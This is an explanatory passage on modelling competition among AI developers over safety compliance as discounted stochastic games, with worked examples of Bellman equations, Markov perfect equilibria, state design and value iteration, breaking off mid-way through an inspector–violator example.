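# Modelling repeated competition among AI developers as discounted stochastic games

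## What a discounted stochastic game is

A discounted stochastic game is a mathematical model of several decision-makers who act repeatedly in a situation that changes, partly by chance and partly because of their actions. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953). *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* lists later applications, including advertising, pricing, fisheries and game-playing programs. The model also suits AI developers, who decide before each release how much safety work to finish. Each developer's choice can change the market or the rules under which all of them make the next decision.

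### From a single choice to a changing situation

Two developers each choose, for one release, whether to comply with a shared safety standard or to cut. A shared safety standard is a requirement that applies to every developer before or during deployment, and cutting means skipping part of it to deploy sooner. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, and we can use the payoffs that Manea (2016) gives for that game in the MIT lecture slides *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining*. The first number in each cell is developer A's payoff, and the second is developer B's.

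| | B complies | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A cuts | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B complies, A earns 2 by cutting and only 1 by complying. If B cuts, A earns 0 by cutting and loses 1 by complying. So A does better by cutting, whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both cut and earn 0, although each would have earned 1 if both had complied. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The game is general-sum because the developers can gain or lose together, unlike in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss.

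If the developers face the same table every period, with no fixed end, they are playing a repeated game. Each can then base its choice on what the other did in the previous period. The table never changes, so even if a developer cuts for fifty periods in a row, the choices and payoffs in the fifty-first are the same as in the first.

That is a poor description of many real rivalries. Suppose that cutting sometimes causes an incident, after which a regulator halts deployment. The next period then starts from a different position, with different payoffs, partly because of what the developers did. Gitmez (2017), in *Recitation 5 Notes*, written for an MIT course, uses the older example of two fishermen who share a stock of fish. Whatever they leave in the water grows at a fixed rate, so today's catch determines tomorrow's stock. The size of the stock is the state, meaning the facts at the start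 of a period that affect current payoffs or what can happen next. A stochastic game is a repeated game with states added. Hansen and Nie, in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information Stochastic Games* (2025), treat an ordinary one-period game played repeatedly as a stochastic game with a single state.

### The parts of the game

To write down a finite game of this kind, a modeller has to specify:

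- the players, numbered 1 to n;
- a finite set of states;
- for each player in each state, a finite set of actions;
- the stage payoff uᵢ(s, a), which is what player i earns in one period when the state is s and a lists everyone's actions;
- the transition probability P(s′ | s, a), the chance that the next state is s′ given the present state and actions;
- the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 by which one multiplies a payoff that arrives one period later.

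In each period the players observe the state, choose their actions simultaneously and collect their stage payoffs. The game then moves to a new state at random, with transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and actions. The state must therefore include anything from the past that still has consequences. For example, if a developer's lead from last year still brings in customers, the state must include who leads.

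Each player wants the largest expected value of the discounted sum

uᵢ(s₀, a₀) + δ·uᵢ(s₁, a₁) + δ²·uᵢ(s₂, a₂) + …

where the subscripts on s and a count periods. Take a developer that earns 3 in every period, with δ = 0.9. Its payoffs count as 3, then 2.7, then 2.43, and so on. The total V of this endless series is easy to find, because after the first payment the developer faces the same series again, one period later: V = 3 + 0.9V. Hence 0.1V = 3 and V = 30. About 19.5 of the 30 comes from the first ten periods and the rest from everything after them.

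Gitmez gives two readings of δ. In the first, δ reflects an interest rate r per period, so δ = 1/(1 + r), and a δ of 0.9 corresponds to a rate of about 11 per cent. In the second, players do not discount, but the game may end after any period, and δ is the chance that it continues. At 0.9 such a game lasts ten periods on average, and ten payoffs of 3 again total 30. The choice matters when an analyst picks a value of δ for AI developers, because a firm's cost of capital and the chance that the whole contest ends would be estimated from different evidence.

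Conventions vary, so the same game can appear with different figures. Hansen and Nie multiply the whole sum by 1 − δ (they write γ for δ), which turns the total for a constant payoff of 3 back into 3. Every total shrinks by the same factor, so comparisons between strategies don't change. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2019) calls λ = 1 − δ the discount factor, so a small λ means patient players. The discount factor can also vary with the state, as in *Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting* (2026), which studies a two-player game that either player can stop.

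### One decision-maker and the Bellman equation

With only one player, the game becomes a Markov decision process. There is no rival to outguess, but the player must still weigh what an action earns now against where it leads. The value function does this bookkeeping: V(s) is the expected discounted total payoff from state s onward. If the player acts as well as possible, V satisfies the Bellman equation,

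V(s) = max over a of [ u(s, a) + δ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words, the value of a state is the best available combination of today's payoff and the discounted value of wherever the player is likely to be tomorrow. The equation replaces a plan for infinitely many periods with one choice per state. The difficulty is that V stands on both sides, so one cannot simply read off the answer.

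A small example with invented numbers illustrates the equation. A developer without rivals earns 3 in any period in which it complies and 4 in any period in which it cuts. Complying is safe, but each period of cutting carries a 10 per cent chance that the authorities shut the developer down for good, after which it earns nothing. Suppose δ = 0.9 and an open business is worth 30, the value of complying for ever. Complying today then gives 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30, and cutting today gives 4 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0) = 28.3. The larger value matches the supposed 30, so 30 solves the equation and complying is optimal. The extra 1 in revenue from cutting does not make up for the risk to future income. A less patient developer, with δ below about 0.77, would value future income so little that cutting would be optimal.

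A rival whose behaviour is fixed adds little difficulty. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* treats the case in which one of two players is a dummy, with no real choice to make, and the game reduces to a Markov decision process. The same reduction applies when a rival's rule of behaviour never changes, because the other developer can treat that rival as part of the environment. The game becomes hard when the rival is solving its own problem at the same time, because its rule is then a best reply to a rule that is still being revised.

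### Strategies and equilibria

A strategy is a complete plan that covers every possible situation, including those the plan itself would avoid. It can depend on the entire history of play. With two developers and two actions each, there are four possible outcomes per period and more than a million possible histories after ten periods, even if the state never changes. A stationary strategy is far simpler because the action depends only on the current state. *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (2013) defends restricting attention to stationary strategies by arguing that, with discounted payoffs, two continuations that start from the same state are strategically the same game.

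The rule may also assign probabilities to actions instead of picking one. A developer might comply with probability 0.7 and cut with probability 0.3, which is a mixed action. Some games have no equilibrium in stationary strategies without mixed actions. Hansen and Nie recall an example by Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman with two players, each of whom controls one state and has two actions there. Its only equilibrium in stationary strategies is mixed.

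In a game that unfolds over time, a Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that a player would never carry out, as long as no one tests it. Subgame perfect equilibrium rules this out by requiring that no developer can gain by deviating after any history, including histories that the equilibrium strategies would never produce. Markov perfect equilibrium also requires that strategies depend only on the state and that no developer can gain by deviating in any state. In the finite games here, the strategies are also stationary. Every Markov perfect equilibrium is subgame perfect because, as Gitmez notes, a player whose rivals all ignore irrelevant history loses nothing by ignoring it too.

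The reverse does not hold, as the repeated dilemma from the table above shows. Under the plan that game theorists call grim trigger, each developer complies as long as nobody has ever cut, and cuts for ever after the first cut by anyone. If both developers are patient enough, this plan is a subgame perfect equilibrium, and both comply in every period. Patient players can also sustain many other patterns. Manea lists one in which both comply for two periods and cut in the third, over and over, and another in which they take turns exploiting each other.

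None of these patterns is a Markov perfect equilibrium. The repeated game has only one state, so a stationary strategy cannot treat a rival that has always complied differently from one that cut yesterday. The only Markov perfect equilibrium is the single-period equilibrium, in which both cut, repeated for ever. According to Gitmez, the concept is meant to be this restrictive, and theorists developed it because games with many subgame perfect equilibria yield almost no predictions. An analyst who studies restraint among developers and admits only Markov perfect equilibria will find no voluntary compliance in the repeated dilemma, however patient the developers are, because the definition alone rules it out.

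Compliance is more feasible in a game with several states, because a developer may comply to avoid a bad next state rather than its rival's retaliation, as the lone developer did when it risked closure. The state can also carry information about past play. In Gitmez's fishing example, if the stock grows without any randomness, the fishermen can agree to catch everything tomorrow if the number of fish differs from exactly 137. Each fisherman's strategy formally depends only on the stock, but the stock reveals whether somebody cheated. Random variation in the stock sometimes removes such equilibria, though Gitmez adds that no general rule guarantees it.

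### Checking one departure at a time

To confirm that a set of strategies is an equilibrium, one must in principle rule out infinitely many alternative plans, including those that deviate more than once. With the one-shot deviation test, it is enough to check that no developer gains, after any history, by changing its action once and then returning to its original strategy.

There are two kinds of history to check for grim trigger. If nobody has cut so far, complying yields 1 in every period, which is worth 10 at δ = 0.9. Cutting once yields 2 now and 0 afterwards, because the strategy is then to cut for ever, so the developer complies. If somebody has already cut, following the strategy yields 0, while complying once yields −1 and then 0, so the developer has no reason to comply and grim trigger passes both checks. For a general δ, the first comparison is between 1/(1 − δ) and 2, so grim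 trigger works for every δ of at least one half.

The test is sufficient because players discount future payoffs. Suppose some elaborate departure from the original strategy brought a gain. Payoffs in the distant future count for almost nothing, so the player could return to the original strategy after a late enough period and still keep part of the gain. By assumption, a single change never helps, so undoing the last change in this shortened plan doesn't lower the player's payoff. The same is then true of the change before it, and so on back to the first. Once every change is undone, the player is following the original strategy but earning more than that strategy pays, which is a contradiction.

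When the distant future matters, a plan can fall short of the best one even if no single change would improve it. Lecture slides from NYU give an example in which one player chooses a or b at every step and receives 1 if they choose a infinitely often, and 0 otherwise. The plan "always b" earns 0, and switching to a any finite number of times still earns 0, but "always a" would earn 1.

Checking whether a set of stationary strategies is a Markov perfect equilibrium takes two steps. The first is to calculate each developer's value in each state when everyone follows those strategies. *Multiagent Learning I*, a set of lecture slides, gives the formula, which is the Bellman equation with the maximum over actions replaced by an average over the actions that the strategies prescribe. The second is to compare each developer's available actions in each state by today's payoff plus the discounted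 value of the next state, with the rivals' strategies held fixed. Every action that the developer uses with positive probability must have the highest total. *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games with Unknown Information Structure* (2022) uses the same principle to restate Markov perfect equilibrium as the equilibrium of a one-period game whose payoffs include the discounted value of future play. With two developers, two states, two actions and no mixing, the check requires four comparisons.

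### Shapley's games and the chance of stopping

In *Stochastic games*, a retrospective on Shapley's paper, Solan and Vieille (2015) credit him with the first general dynamic model of a game. His version was narrower than the one set out above. It had two players with strictly opposed interests, finitely many states and actions, and no discount factor. Instead, Shapley required that the game have some chance of ending after every step, whatever the players had just done (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Stochastic game*). Play therefore ends with probability 1, and expected total payoffs stay finite.

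*Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) derives a bound on the expected total payoff. Let M be the largest possible stage payoff, ignoring its sign, and s the smallest stopping probability anywhere in the game. The expected total is then at most M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + …, which equals M/s. With M = 3 and s = 0.1 the bound is 30, the same total that a constant payoff of 3 reached at δ = 0.9, because the chance of survival, 1 − s, shrinks each successive term just as the discount factor did.

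Unlike a single fixed δ, stopping probabilities can depend on what the players choose. *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2018) notes that Shapley had already seen this. In the lone developer's case, we can replace discounting with a probability that its business continues, set at 0.9 after it complies and 0.81 after it cuts. Each probability accounts for both impatience and the danger of closure. Complying is still worth 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30, and cutting is still worth 4 + 0.81 × 30 = 28.3.

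Shapley proved that each starting state in games of this type has a value, which is the expected total that the first player can guarantee and the second player can stop the first from exceeding. He also proved that both players can do this with stationary strategies, using a convergence argument that also provides a method of calculation. AI developers are seldom pure opponents, since a serious accident can hurt them all. Fink and Takahashi later proved that general-sum discounted stochastic games with any finite number of players have an equilibrium in stationary strategies.

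## Describing competing AI developers by states, actions and payoffs

Fink and Takahashi's result guarantees an equilibrium once the modeller has specified the states, actions, payoffs and transition probabilities. In a model of competition among AI developers, the modeller has to choose all of these, and the choices determine which kinds of restraint the model can represent.

### What belongs in the state

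*Markov Perfect Equilibrium* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001) gives a general rule for defining the state, which is to sort the possible histories of play into as few groups as possible. Two histories can share a group if every player faces the same decision problem after both, as long as the other players also treat the two alike. The state is the group that contains the current history. In practice, a modeller can check each candidate for inclusion in the state by asking whether a difference in it alone would change any later payoff, available action or probability. The modeller can leave out an AI system that a developer withdrew two years ago, unless it still affects one of these, for example through an open lawsuit.

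Capability is an obvious candidate for the state variable. *The Power Game* (2026), an unsigned draft about two laboratories that compete by training AI systems, describes a model in which the state can be reduced to one number, the gap between the laboratories' capabilities. A task in this model is a chain of n steps, and one failed step ruins it. A system of capability q completes the chain with probability e^(−λn), where λ = e^(−q). Each extra unit of q divides λ by about 2.7, and producers respond by attempting tasks about 2.7 times as long. The value of their best task grows in proportion to e^(aq), where a measures how strongly value rises with length. The ratio between the two laboratories' values is then e^(ag), where g = q₁ − q₂ is the capability gap. Laboratories at levels 3 and 2 are therefore in the same competitive position as laboratories at 13 and 12.

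The gap between two developers' capabilities does not fully describe the state if the danger depends on how advanced the leader is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, assume that a disaster becomes possible once the leader's capability exceeds a safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or institutions. With the threshold at 4, developers at 13 and 12 are at risk but developers at 3 and 2 are not, although the gap is 1 in both cases. The state therefore contains each developer's capability and the threshold. In their model, the threshold rises at a fixed speed whatever the developers do. If the developers' testing also produced safety knowledge, the transition probabilities would have to reflect that, and each developer might wait for its rival to do the testing.

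Describing the gap between developers may itself take several numbers. An economic model of competition over artificial general intelligence (AGI) from RAND, an American research organisation, tracks separate gaps in technology quality, deployment intensity and hardware capacity, and sometimes in capital. Tracking them separately is useful when they change at different speeds. For example, a developer with the better system but fewer chips may lead today and still expect to fall behind.

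*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing race models for neglecting social context, such as user expectations and regulatory scrutiny. A modeller could add the legal regime to the state, along with a three-level variable for public trust that falls after each incident and recovers slowly. Trust belongs in the state only if it affects something else in the model, such as sales or the chance that a regulator intervenes.

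A quantity that stays fixed throughout the game is a parameter, not part of the state. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), for example, treats the capability gap between two countries, the winner's advantage and the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence as parameters, and examines when each country would prefer to race or pause.

The state can also include a count of past choices. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race game by Domingos and Han in which two companies choose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe adds 1 to a company's progress and Unsafe adds 1.5, but Unsafe choices also increase the company's risk of failure at the end. The state must record how often each company has chosen Unsafe. Progress does not need a separate entry because it equals the number of rounds played plus half the number of Unsafe choices.

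### What counts as an action

Developers can train systems, test them, release them or hold them back, but *The Power Game* includes only training. Each laboratory chooses an amount x, which uses x²/2 units of compute, so doubling x takes four times the compute. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm choose a speed of development between zero (a pause) and one (a full race), at no direct cost. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the only action is to deploy AGI, and the game ends when one player does. That setting is suitable for studying when a player deploys, but it cannot describe a developer that releases one system, watches what happens and changes its procedures before releasing the next.

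A release decision can also have more than two options. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) study a laboratory whose new model can help people repair or exploit software flaws. The laboratory can release the model to everyone, withhold it from everyone, or give defenders early access for a period it chooses. A defender and an attacker then play a stochastic game. The defender must detect a flaw, then build, test and ship a patch. The attacker must detect the flaw and build an exploit, or reverse-engineer one from a shipped patch.

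Each side takes one action per round, and detection, building and testing succeed only with some probability. If a test succeeds half the time, testing takes two rounds on average, during which the attacker can make progress. This delay already hurts the defender, so the model doesn't need a separate penalty for testing. The available actions also depend on the state, as the defender can't ship a patch before testing it. A model of AI developers could similarly represent a licensing law by removing the option to release a system until it has passed its tests.

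The modeller must also fix the length of a period, because a developer that cuts back on safety keeps its advantage for one period before its rival can respond. That advantage lasts a year if periods are years and a month if they are months. The other numbers must change to match the period. A discount factor of 0.9 per year becomes about 0.991 per month, and an incident probability of 20 per cent per year becomes about 1.8 per cent per month.

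### How payoffs depend on rivals

In *The Power Game*, one laboratory's training makes compute more expensive for the other. The price of compute is W/(Q − T), where W is what households spend on AI services, Q is the total supply of compute and T is the total amount the two laboratories use for training. Compared with the price when there is no training, the price is twice as high when training uses half of all compute and ten times as high when it uses nine tenths.

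The laboratories' relative position matters too. Before the cost of compute, laboratory 1 earns

π(g) = ω[ s·(L(ag) − ½) + (1 − s)·max(0, 2 sinh(ag/2)) ],

where g is the gap after this period's training, ω is the size of the prize and L(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A share s of the prize comes from problems that need to be solved only once, and L(ag) is the probability that laboratory 1 solves them first. The rest comes from services that customers buy repeatedly. Competition on price leaves the laggard with nothing from these services, while the leader earns the difference in quality, which is the sinh term. With a = ω = 1 and s = ½, a lead of one unit pays about 0.64 more than parity, and a deficit of one unit pays about 0.12 less. Laboratories that are level thus gain much more from moving ahead than they lose from falling behind.

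*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives the first player to deploy AGI an expected payoff of

(1 − S)·π·V − (1 − π)·D − I.

In this formula, V is the economic value of AGI, S is the follower's market share, π is the probability that the system is aligned, D is the cost of a global catastrophe and I is the investment. With the invented values V = 100, π = 0.9, D = 500 and I = 5, deployment is worth 90 − 50 − 5 = 35 if the winner takes the whole market (S = 0), but 54 − 50 − 5 = −1 if the follower keeps 40 per cent (S = 0.4).

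The model assumes that S is close to zero. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* objects to the field's reliance on winner-takes-all races, because advanced AI may support several products side by side. The example shows how much this assumption matters, since the two cases have the same risk and differ only in how the market is split.

Landolt and colleagues model the contest between attacker and defender as zero-sum. They argue that this gives an upper bound on harm, because a real attacker would also weigh its own costs and attack less. The same assumption would suit AI developers poorly, since it would rule out any common interest in avoiding a disaster.

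### Incidents and permanent disasters

In the model, an incident that developers can recover from is an ordinary change of state. The modeller specifies its probability under each combination of actions, what each developer earns afterwards, and the chance of recovery. RAND (2026) warns that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of the environment. If they do, a model should allow them to happen repeatedly.

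Modelling a permanent disaster requires an absorbing state, which play never leaves. The usual stage payoff there is 0 for every developer, so the state's value is also 0. Fudenberg and Koh, for example, assume that a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Setting the payoff after a disaster to zero is a substantive assumption. A developer that loses 1 in every period has a value of −10 at δ = 0.9, so it would prefer the disaster to staying in business. To avoid this, the modeller must either choose ordinary payoffs that make survival worth more than zero or add a loss from the disaster itself. The modeller can include a one-time loss of D by giving the absorbing state a stage payoff of −(1 − δ)D, which has a discounted sum of −D. With D = 500 and δ = 0.9, this is −50 per period. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to support if firms took wider social losses into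 account.

Who bears the damage also matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster hits both firms, so each firm's haste endangers the other. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, each company runs its own risk, and a failure wipes out everything it has earned during the race. Stage payoffs that a company has already received stay in its discounted sum, so to fit this game into the standard form, a modeller has to record each company's accumulated earnings in the state and pay them out only at the end.

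The hazard, the probability of disaster per period given that none has happened yet, can depend on current actions or on the position the developers have reached. If it depends only on actions, a pause makes everyone safe immediately. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it depends on how far the leading capability exceeds the safety threshold, so existing systems remain dangerous during a pause until safety catches up.

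### Time preference and survival in one factor

Suppose a developer multiplies a payoff one period later by d because of time preference alone, and the hazard is h. If a disaster leaves nothing, the value of the present state is

V(s) = u + d·[(1 − h)·V(s′) + h·0] = u + d(1 − h)·V(s′),

where s′ is the next state if no disaster occurs. The developer therefore behaves as if there were no disaster and its discount factor were

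δ = d(1 − h).

With d = 0.95 and h = 0.05, the effective discount factor is 0.9025. Fudenberg and Koh do the same in continuous time, multiplying a payoff at time t by e^(−rt−Λ), where r is the discount rate and Λ is the hazard accumulated up to t. Adding rates in an exponent is equivalent to multiplying the factors for each period.

The combined factor is enough to calculate values, but policy analysis needs to separate discounting from the hazard, because a safety measure can reduce only the hazard. For a developer with constant earnings, halving the hazard from 5 to 2.5 per cent raises the value of the business by about 32 per cent if d = 0.95, but by only 9 per cent if d = 0.8.

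The effective factor can vary with time as well as with the players' actions. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, the race continues with probability 1 after each of the first four rounds and 0.8 after each later one, for an average of nine rounds, so the state must include the round number until it reaches five. The formula also assumes that a disaster is worth 0. If a disaster brings a loss of D, the modeller must subtract d·h·D from the stage payoff.

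### Putting the capability gap on a grid

A capability gap can take any value in a range, but a finite game needs a list of states. The usual solution is a grid of evenly spaced values. In *The Power Game*, the gap changes according to

g′ = (1 − μ)g + x₁ − x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of training and μ is the fraction of the lead that disappears each period through imitation. The new gap will often lie between two grid points, so the modeller needs a rule for assigning it to one of them.

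If μ = 0.1, the lead is 1 and both sides train equally, the new gap is 0.9, which is not on a grid of whole numbers. If the modeller rounds to the nearest grid point, the gap returns to 1, and imitation never reduces the lead. Interpolation instead moves the gap to 1 with probability 0.9 and to 0 with probability 0.1, which keeps the average gap correct but adds randomness that the original equation did not have. A finer grid reduces both errors.

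A coarse grid of actions can make a model wrongly predict that laboratories won't train. Suppose that the laboratories are level and neither trains. *The Power Game* proves that this is not an equilibrium of the one-period game if the laboratories can choose any amount of training. A small amount ε brings a gain roughly proportional to ε, while the cost of compute is roughly proportional to ε², so the gain exceeds the cost when ε is small enough. On a grid, however, a laboratory can't train less than the smallest positive amount available. If that amount costs more than it brings in, neither laboratory will train.

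For example, let a = ω = 1, let the whole prize come from problems that need solving only once, and keep the price of compute at 1. Training of 0.2 earns 0.050 and costs 0.020, so it is profitable, while training of 1 earns 0.231 and costs 0.5. A modeller who allowed only 0 and 1 would find that both laboratories do not train, and could mistake this for restraint. With these numbers, the error appears whenever the smallest positive amount allowed is 0.5 or more. The modeller can rule it out by checking that the smallest positive amount on the grid earns more than it costs when the rival is inactive.

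*Reliability, Compute Scarcity, and Frontier AI Races*, a longer version of the draft, also unsigned, reports a test of the infinite game on three grids with the same economic assumptions. With 15 gap values and 4 training levels, the laboratories stayed close to parity for ten periods. With 21 or 25 gap values and 5 training levels, they were almost certain to move apart. But only the calculation with 21 gap values converged, so the apparent restraint on the coarsest grid may partly reflect an unfinished calculation.

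### How the number of states grows

The three-period version of *The Power Game* has 41 gap values and 7 training levels. Solving it requires finding an equilibrium for each gap in each period, which makes 123 small games with 49 possible outcomes each. A computer can do this easily, but the problem grows quickly with more developers.

Five developers with 20 capability levels each have 20⁵ = 3.2 million joint states. If each developer can either comply or cut, each state has 32 combinations of actions, so the modeller needs transition probabilities for more than 100 million cases. Ten developers would have about 10 trillion joint states.

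The number of states falls if rivals are interchangeable, because a developer then needs to know only its own level and how many rivals are at each level. Four interchangeable rivals can be distributed over 20 levels in 8,855 ways, and multiplying by the developer's own 20 levels gives 177,100 states. This shortcut is valid only if rivals at the same level behave alike and have the same effect on others. It fails if, for example, one rival publishes its models for anyone to use or answers to a different regulator.

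If only differences in capability matter, the modeller can instead record how far each developer is behind the leader. This reduces the 400 joint states for two developers to 39, but still leaves 723,901 for five developers because four differences remain.

Each item added to the state multiplies the number of possible states. Adding three levels of public trust and two legal regimes would turn 177,100 states into more than a million. Landolt and colleagues limit the number of software flaws in their model for the same reason. In a ten-round contest, their description of the state allows 1,815 combinations for one flaw and about 49 million for three, although many of these can never occur in play. *Reliability, Compute Scarcity, and Frontier AI Races* avoids the problem by considering only a leader and one challenger that use the same class of hardware. It notes that a game with more firms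 would need a larger state and new calculations.

### A two-developer example

The following example has only two states, so readers can check every calculation by hand. All its numbers are invented. In each period, developers A and B each choose to comply with a shared safety standard or cut corners. In the state Open, they can deploy their systems normally. In the state Restricted, a regulator has halted deployment for both after an incident. The discount factor is δ = 0.9.

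The stage payoffs in Open are as follows, with A's payoff first.

| Open | B complies | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cuts | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In Restricted, both earn 0 whatever they do. The transition probabilities are:

| Present state | Actions | Next state Open | Next state Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | both comply | 1 | 0 |
| Open | one complies, one cuts | 0.8 | 0.2 |
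| Open | both cut | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Restricted | any | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Within a single period, the game in Open is again a prisoner's dilemma. Cutting raises a developer's payoff from 3 to 5 if the rival complies and from 0 to 1 if the rival cuts. But it adds 20 percentage points to the probability of an incident, after which the regulator halts both developers regardless of who cut. A restriction lasts ten periods on average. In the long run, the game is in Open one fifth of the time if both developers always cut when they can deploy, and one third of the time if exactly one does.

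Whether fear of a restriction is enough to make a developer comply depends on the value of being in Open. That value depends on what both developers will do later, so it cannot be calculated from the transition table alone.

If the probability of returning from Restricted were 0 instead of 0.1, Restricted would be an absorbing state with payoff zero, and the incident would be a permanent disaster. The effective discount factor in Open would then be 0.9 with no cutters, 0.72 with one and 0.54 with two. In the original example, Restricted has a positive value because deployment may resume.

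### What the form assumes

The example assumes that both developers know the probability of an incident. Suppose instead that they think it is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3 when one developer cuts, so the average is still 0.2. After one period in which a single developer cuts and nothing happens, the probability they assign to 0.3 falls from 50 to about 44 per cent. After ten such periods it is about 7 per cent. The developers' beliefs affect their choices, so the state must now include them. A belief can take any value between 0 and 1, so it needs another grid. Cutting also gives the developers information about how dangerous cutting is, and each has to take this into account.

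The model also assumes that everyone observes the state, which is doubtful when laboratories use systems internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint becomes harder to sustain when capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a player that learns about changes in its environment only after a delay but can remember some of its own actions. If a developer in the example saw the state three periods late, it would have to combine the last observed state with its own three choices since then. It would face 16 possible situations instead of two, before considering what its rival may have done.

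Landolt and colleagues assume that the defender can see the attacker's exact progress. They argue that this overstates the defender's strength, so the benefit they find from early access comes only from the difference in AI capability. They also cite Bao and colleagues, who replaced a partly hidden state with a belief about it in a model of cyber conflict. When developers have different information, one belief is not enough, because each developer must also consider what the others know. Fershtman and Pakes, in *Finite State Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, limit this problem by letting each player base its strategy only on the relevant variables it observes. The strategy must be optimal given the player's beliefs about how those variables will change.

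Moves are simultaneous if neither developer sees the other's current choice before making its own, even if the two decisions happen at different times. If B could see A's choice first, the state would have to record whose turn it is and what A has just done. The example would then have four states: Open before A's move, Open after A complies, Open after A cuts, and Restricted. Developers who take turns may still need mixed actions, as in the game by Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman. In Landolt and colleagues' model, the laboratory moves first and commits to a release policy for the whole contest. This is reasonable if outsiders can hold the laboratory to its policy. If the laboratory can change the policy later, its decision should be modelled as an action within the game.

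Finally, the payoffs and transition probabilities follow the same rules in every period. If the modeller knows in advance how the rules will change, the date can become part of the state. Landolt and colleagues include a round counter because access to the new model changes during the contest. They also end the game after a fixed number of rounds, to isolate the release of one generation of models. A law that may change at random can be represented by a state, as with Restricted. A regulator that responds to what it expects developers to do is harder to include, because the modeller has to add it as a third player and specify its actions and its payoffs, which depend on its goals.

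## Value iteration and why it converges

Value iteration calculates the value of each state, such as Open in the two-developer example, by guessing a value for every state and repeatedly correcting all the guesses. It is guaranteed to work if a single decision-maker controls every action or if two players have exactly opposed interests.

The single-planner and zero-sum cases are useful for modelling rival AI developers, although neither describes them. A single planner's solution gives the most the developers could earn together, and a zero-sum game suits a contest between an inspector and a firm that hides a violation.

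### The algorithm for one decision-maker

Each round of corrections is a sweep. With Vₖ(s) for the value of state s after k sweeps, the algorithm is:

1. Choose a starting value V₀(s) for every state, for example 0.
2. For every state s and action a, calculate u(s, a) + δ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ(s′), which is today's payoff plus the discounted average of the current guesses for the next state.
3. Let Vₖ₊₁(s) be the largest of these totals in state s.
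4. If the values have changed by little enough, stop. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the new values.
5. In each state, choose the action with the largest total.

If the starting values are all 0, V₁ is the most the decision-maker can earn in one period, V₂ is the most it can earn in two, and so on. *Smoothed Analysis of Policy Iteration and Value Iteration* (Loff and Skomra, 2026) describes Richard Bellman's original algorithm in these terms. Each sweep turns the solution of a game that stops after k periods into the solution of one that stops after k + 1.

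### A planner for the two developers

Suppose a planner chooses for both developers to maximize their joint payoff. In Open, the average payoff per developer is 3 if both comply, 2.5 if one cuts (the average of 0 and 5) and 1 if both cut. In Restricted, it is 0.

The first sweep, starting from 0, gives 3 in Open and 0 in Restricted. In the second sweep, the totals in Open are:

- both comply: 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7
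- one cuts: 2.5 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0) = 4.66
- both cut: 1 + 0.9 × (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0) = 2.62

The new value of Open is therefore 5.7. Restricted is now worth 0.9 × (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0) = 0.27.

| Sweeps | Open | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 5.70 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 8.13 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 19.54 | 5.67 |
| 76 | 29.99 | 14.20 |
| Limit | 30.00 | 14.21 |

Joint compliance has the largest total in every sweep because it gives the highest immediate payoff and keeps the game in Open, which is never worth less than Restricted. The value of Open after k sweeps is therefore 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … with k terms, or 30(1 − 0.9ᵏ). The error is 30 × 0.9ᵏ, which first falls below 0.01 after 76 sweeps. The error in Restricted is always smaller.

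The limits satisfy the Bellman equation. With values of 30 for Open and 14.21 for Restricted, joint compliance is worth 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30 per developer, compared with about 26.7 if one developer cuts today and 22.3 if both do. The planner found the right action in the first sweep, and the other 75 only made the values more accurate. Policy iteration takes advantage of this by revising the strategy directly.

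The planner counts only the developers' own payoffs, so the stage payoffs would need a separate term for any harm to the public. The result also doesn't show whether A and B would comply if each chose for itself.

### The value of a matrix game

With two opposed players, we can't just take the largest total, because each total also depends on what the other player does. An inspection game shows what to do instead. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* lists travelling inspection as an application of stochastic games. The version here is much simpler and uses invented numbers.

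In each period, an inspector chooses one of two sites, such as data centres, to check, while a violator simultaneously chooses one for a prohibited training run. If they choose the same site, the inspector receives 1 and the game ends. Otherwise, the inspector receives nothing and the same game continues, with δ = 0.8. If we interpret δ as the probability that the violator needs another period after a miss, the value of the game is the probability that the inspector ever catches the violator.

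In the terms of *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, this is an absorbing game, because it has only one state that play can leave. Let V be the current guess for the value of that state. The inspector's totals form a matrix:

| | Violator uses site 1 | Violator uses site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks site 1 | 1 | 0.8V |
| Inspector checks site 2 | 0.8V | 1 |

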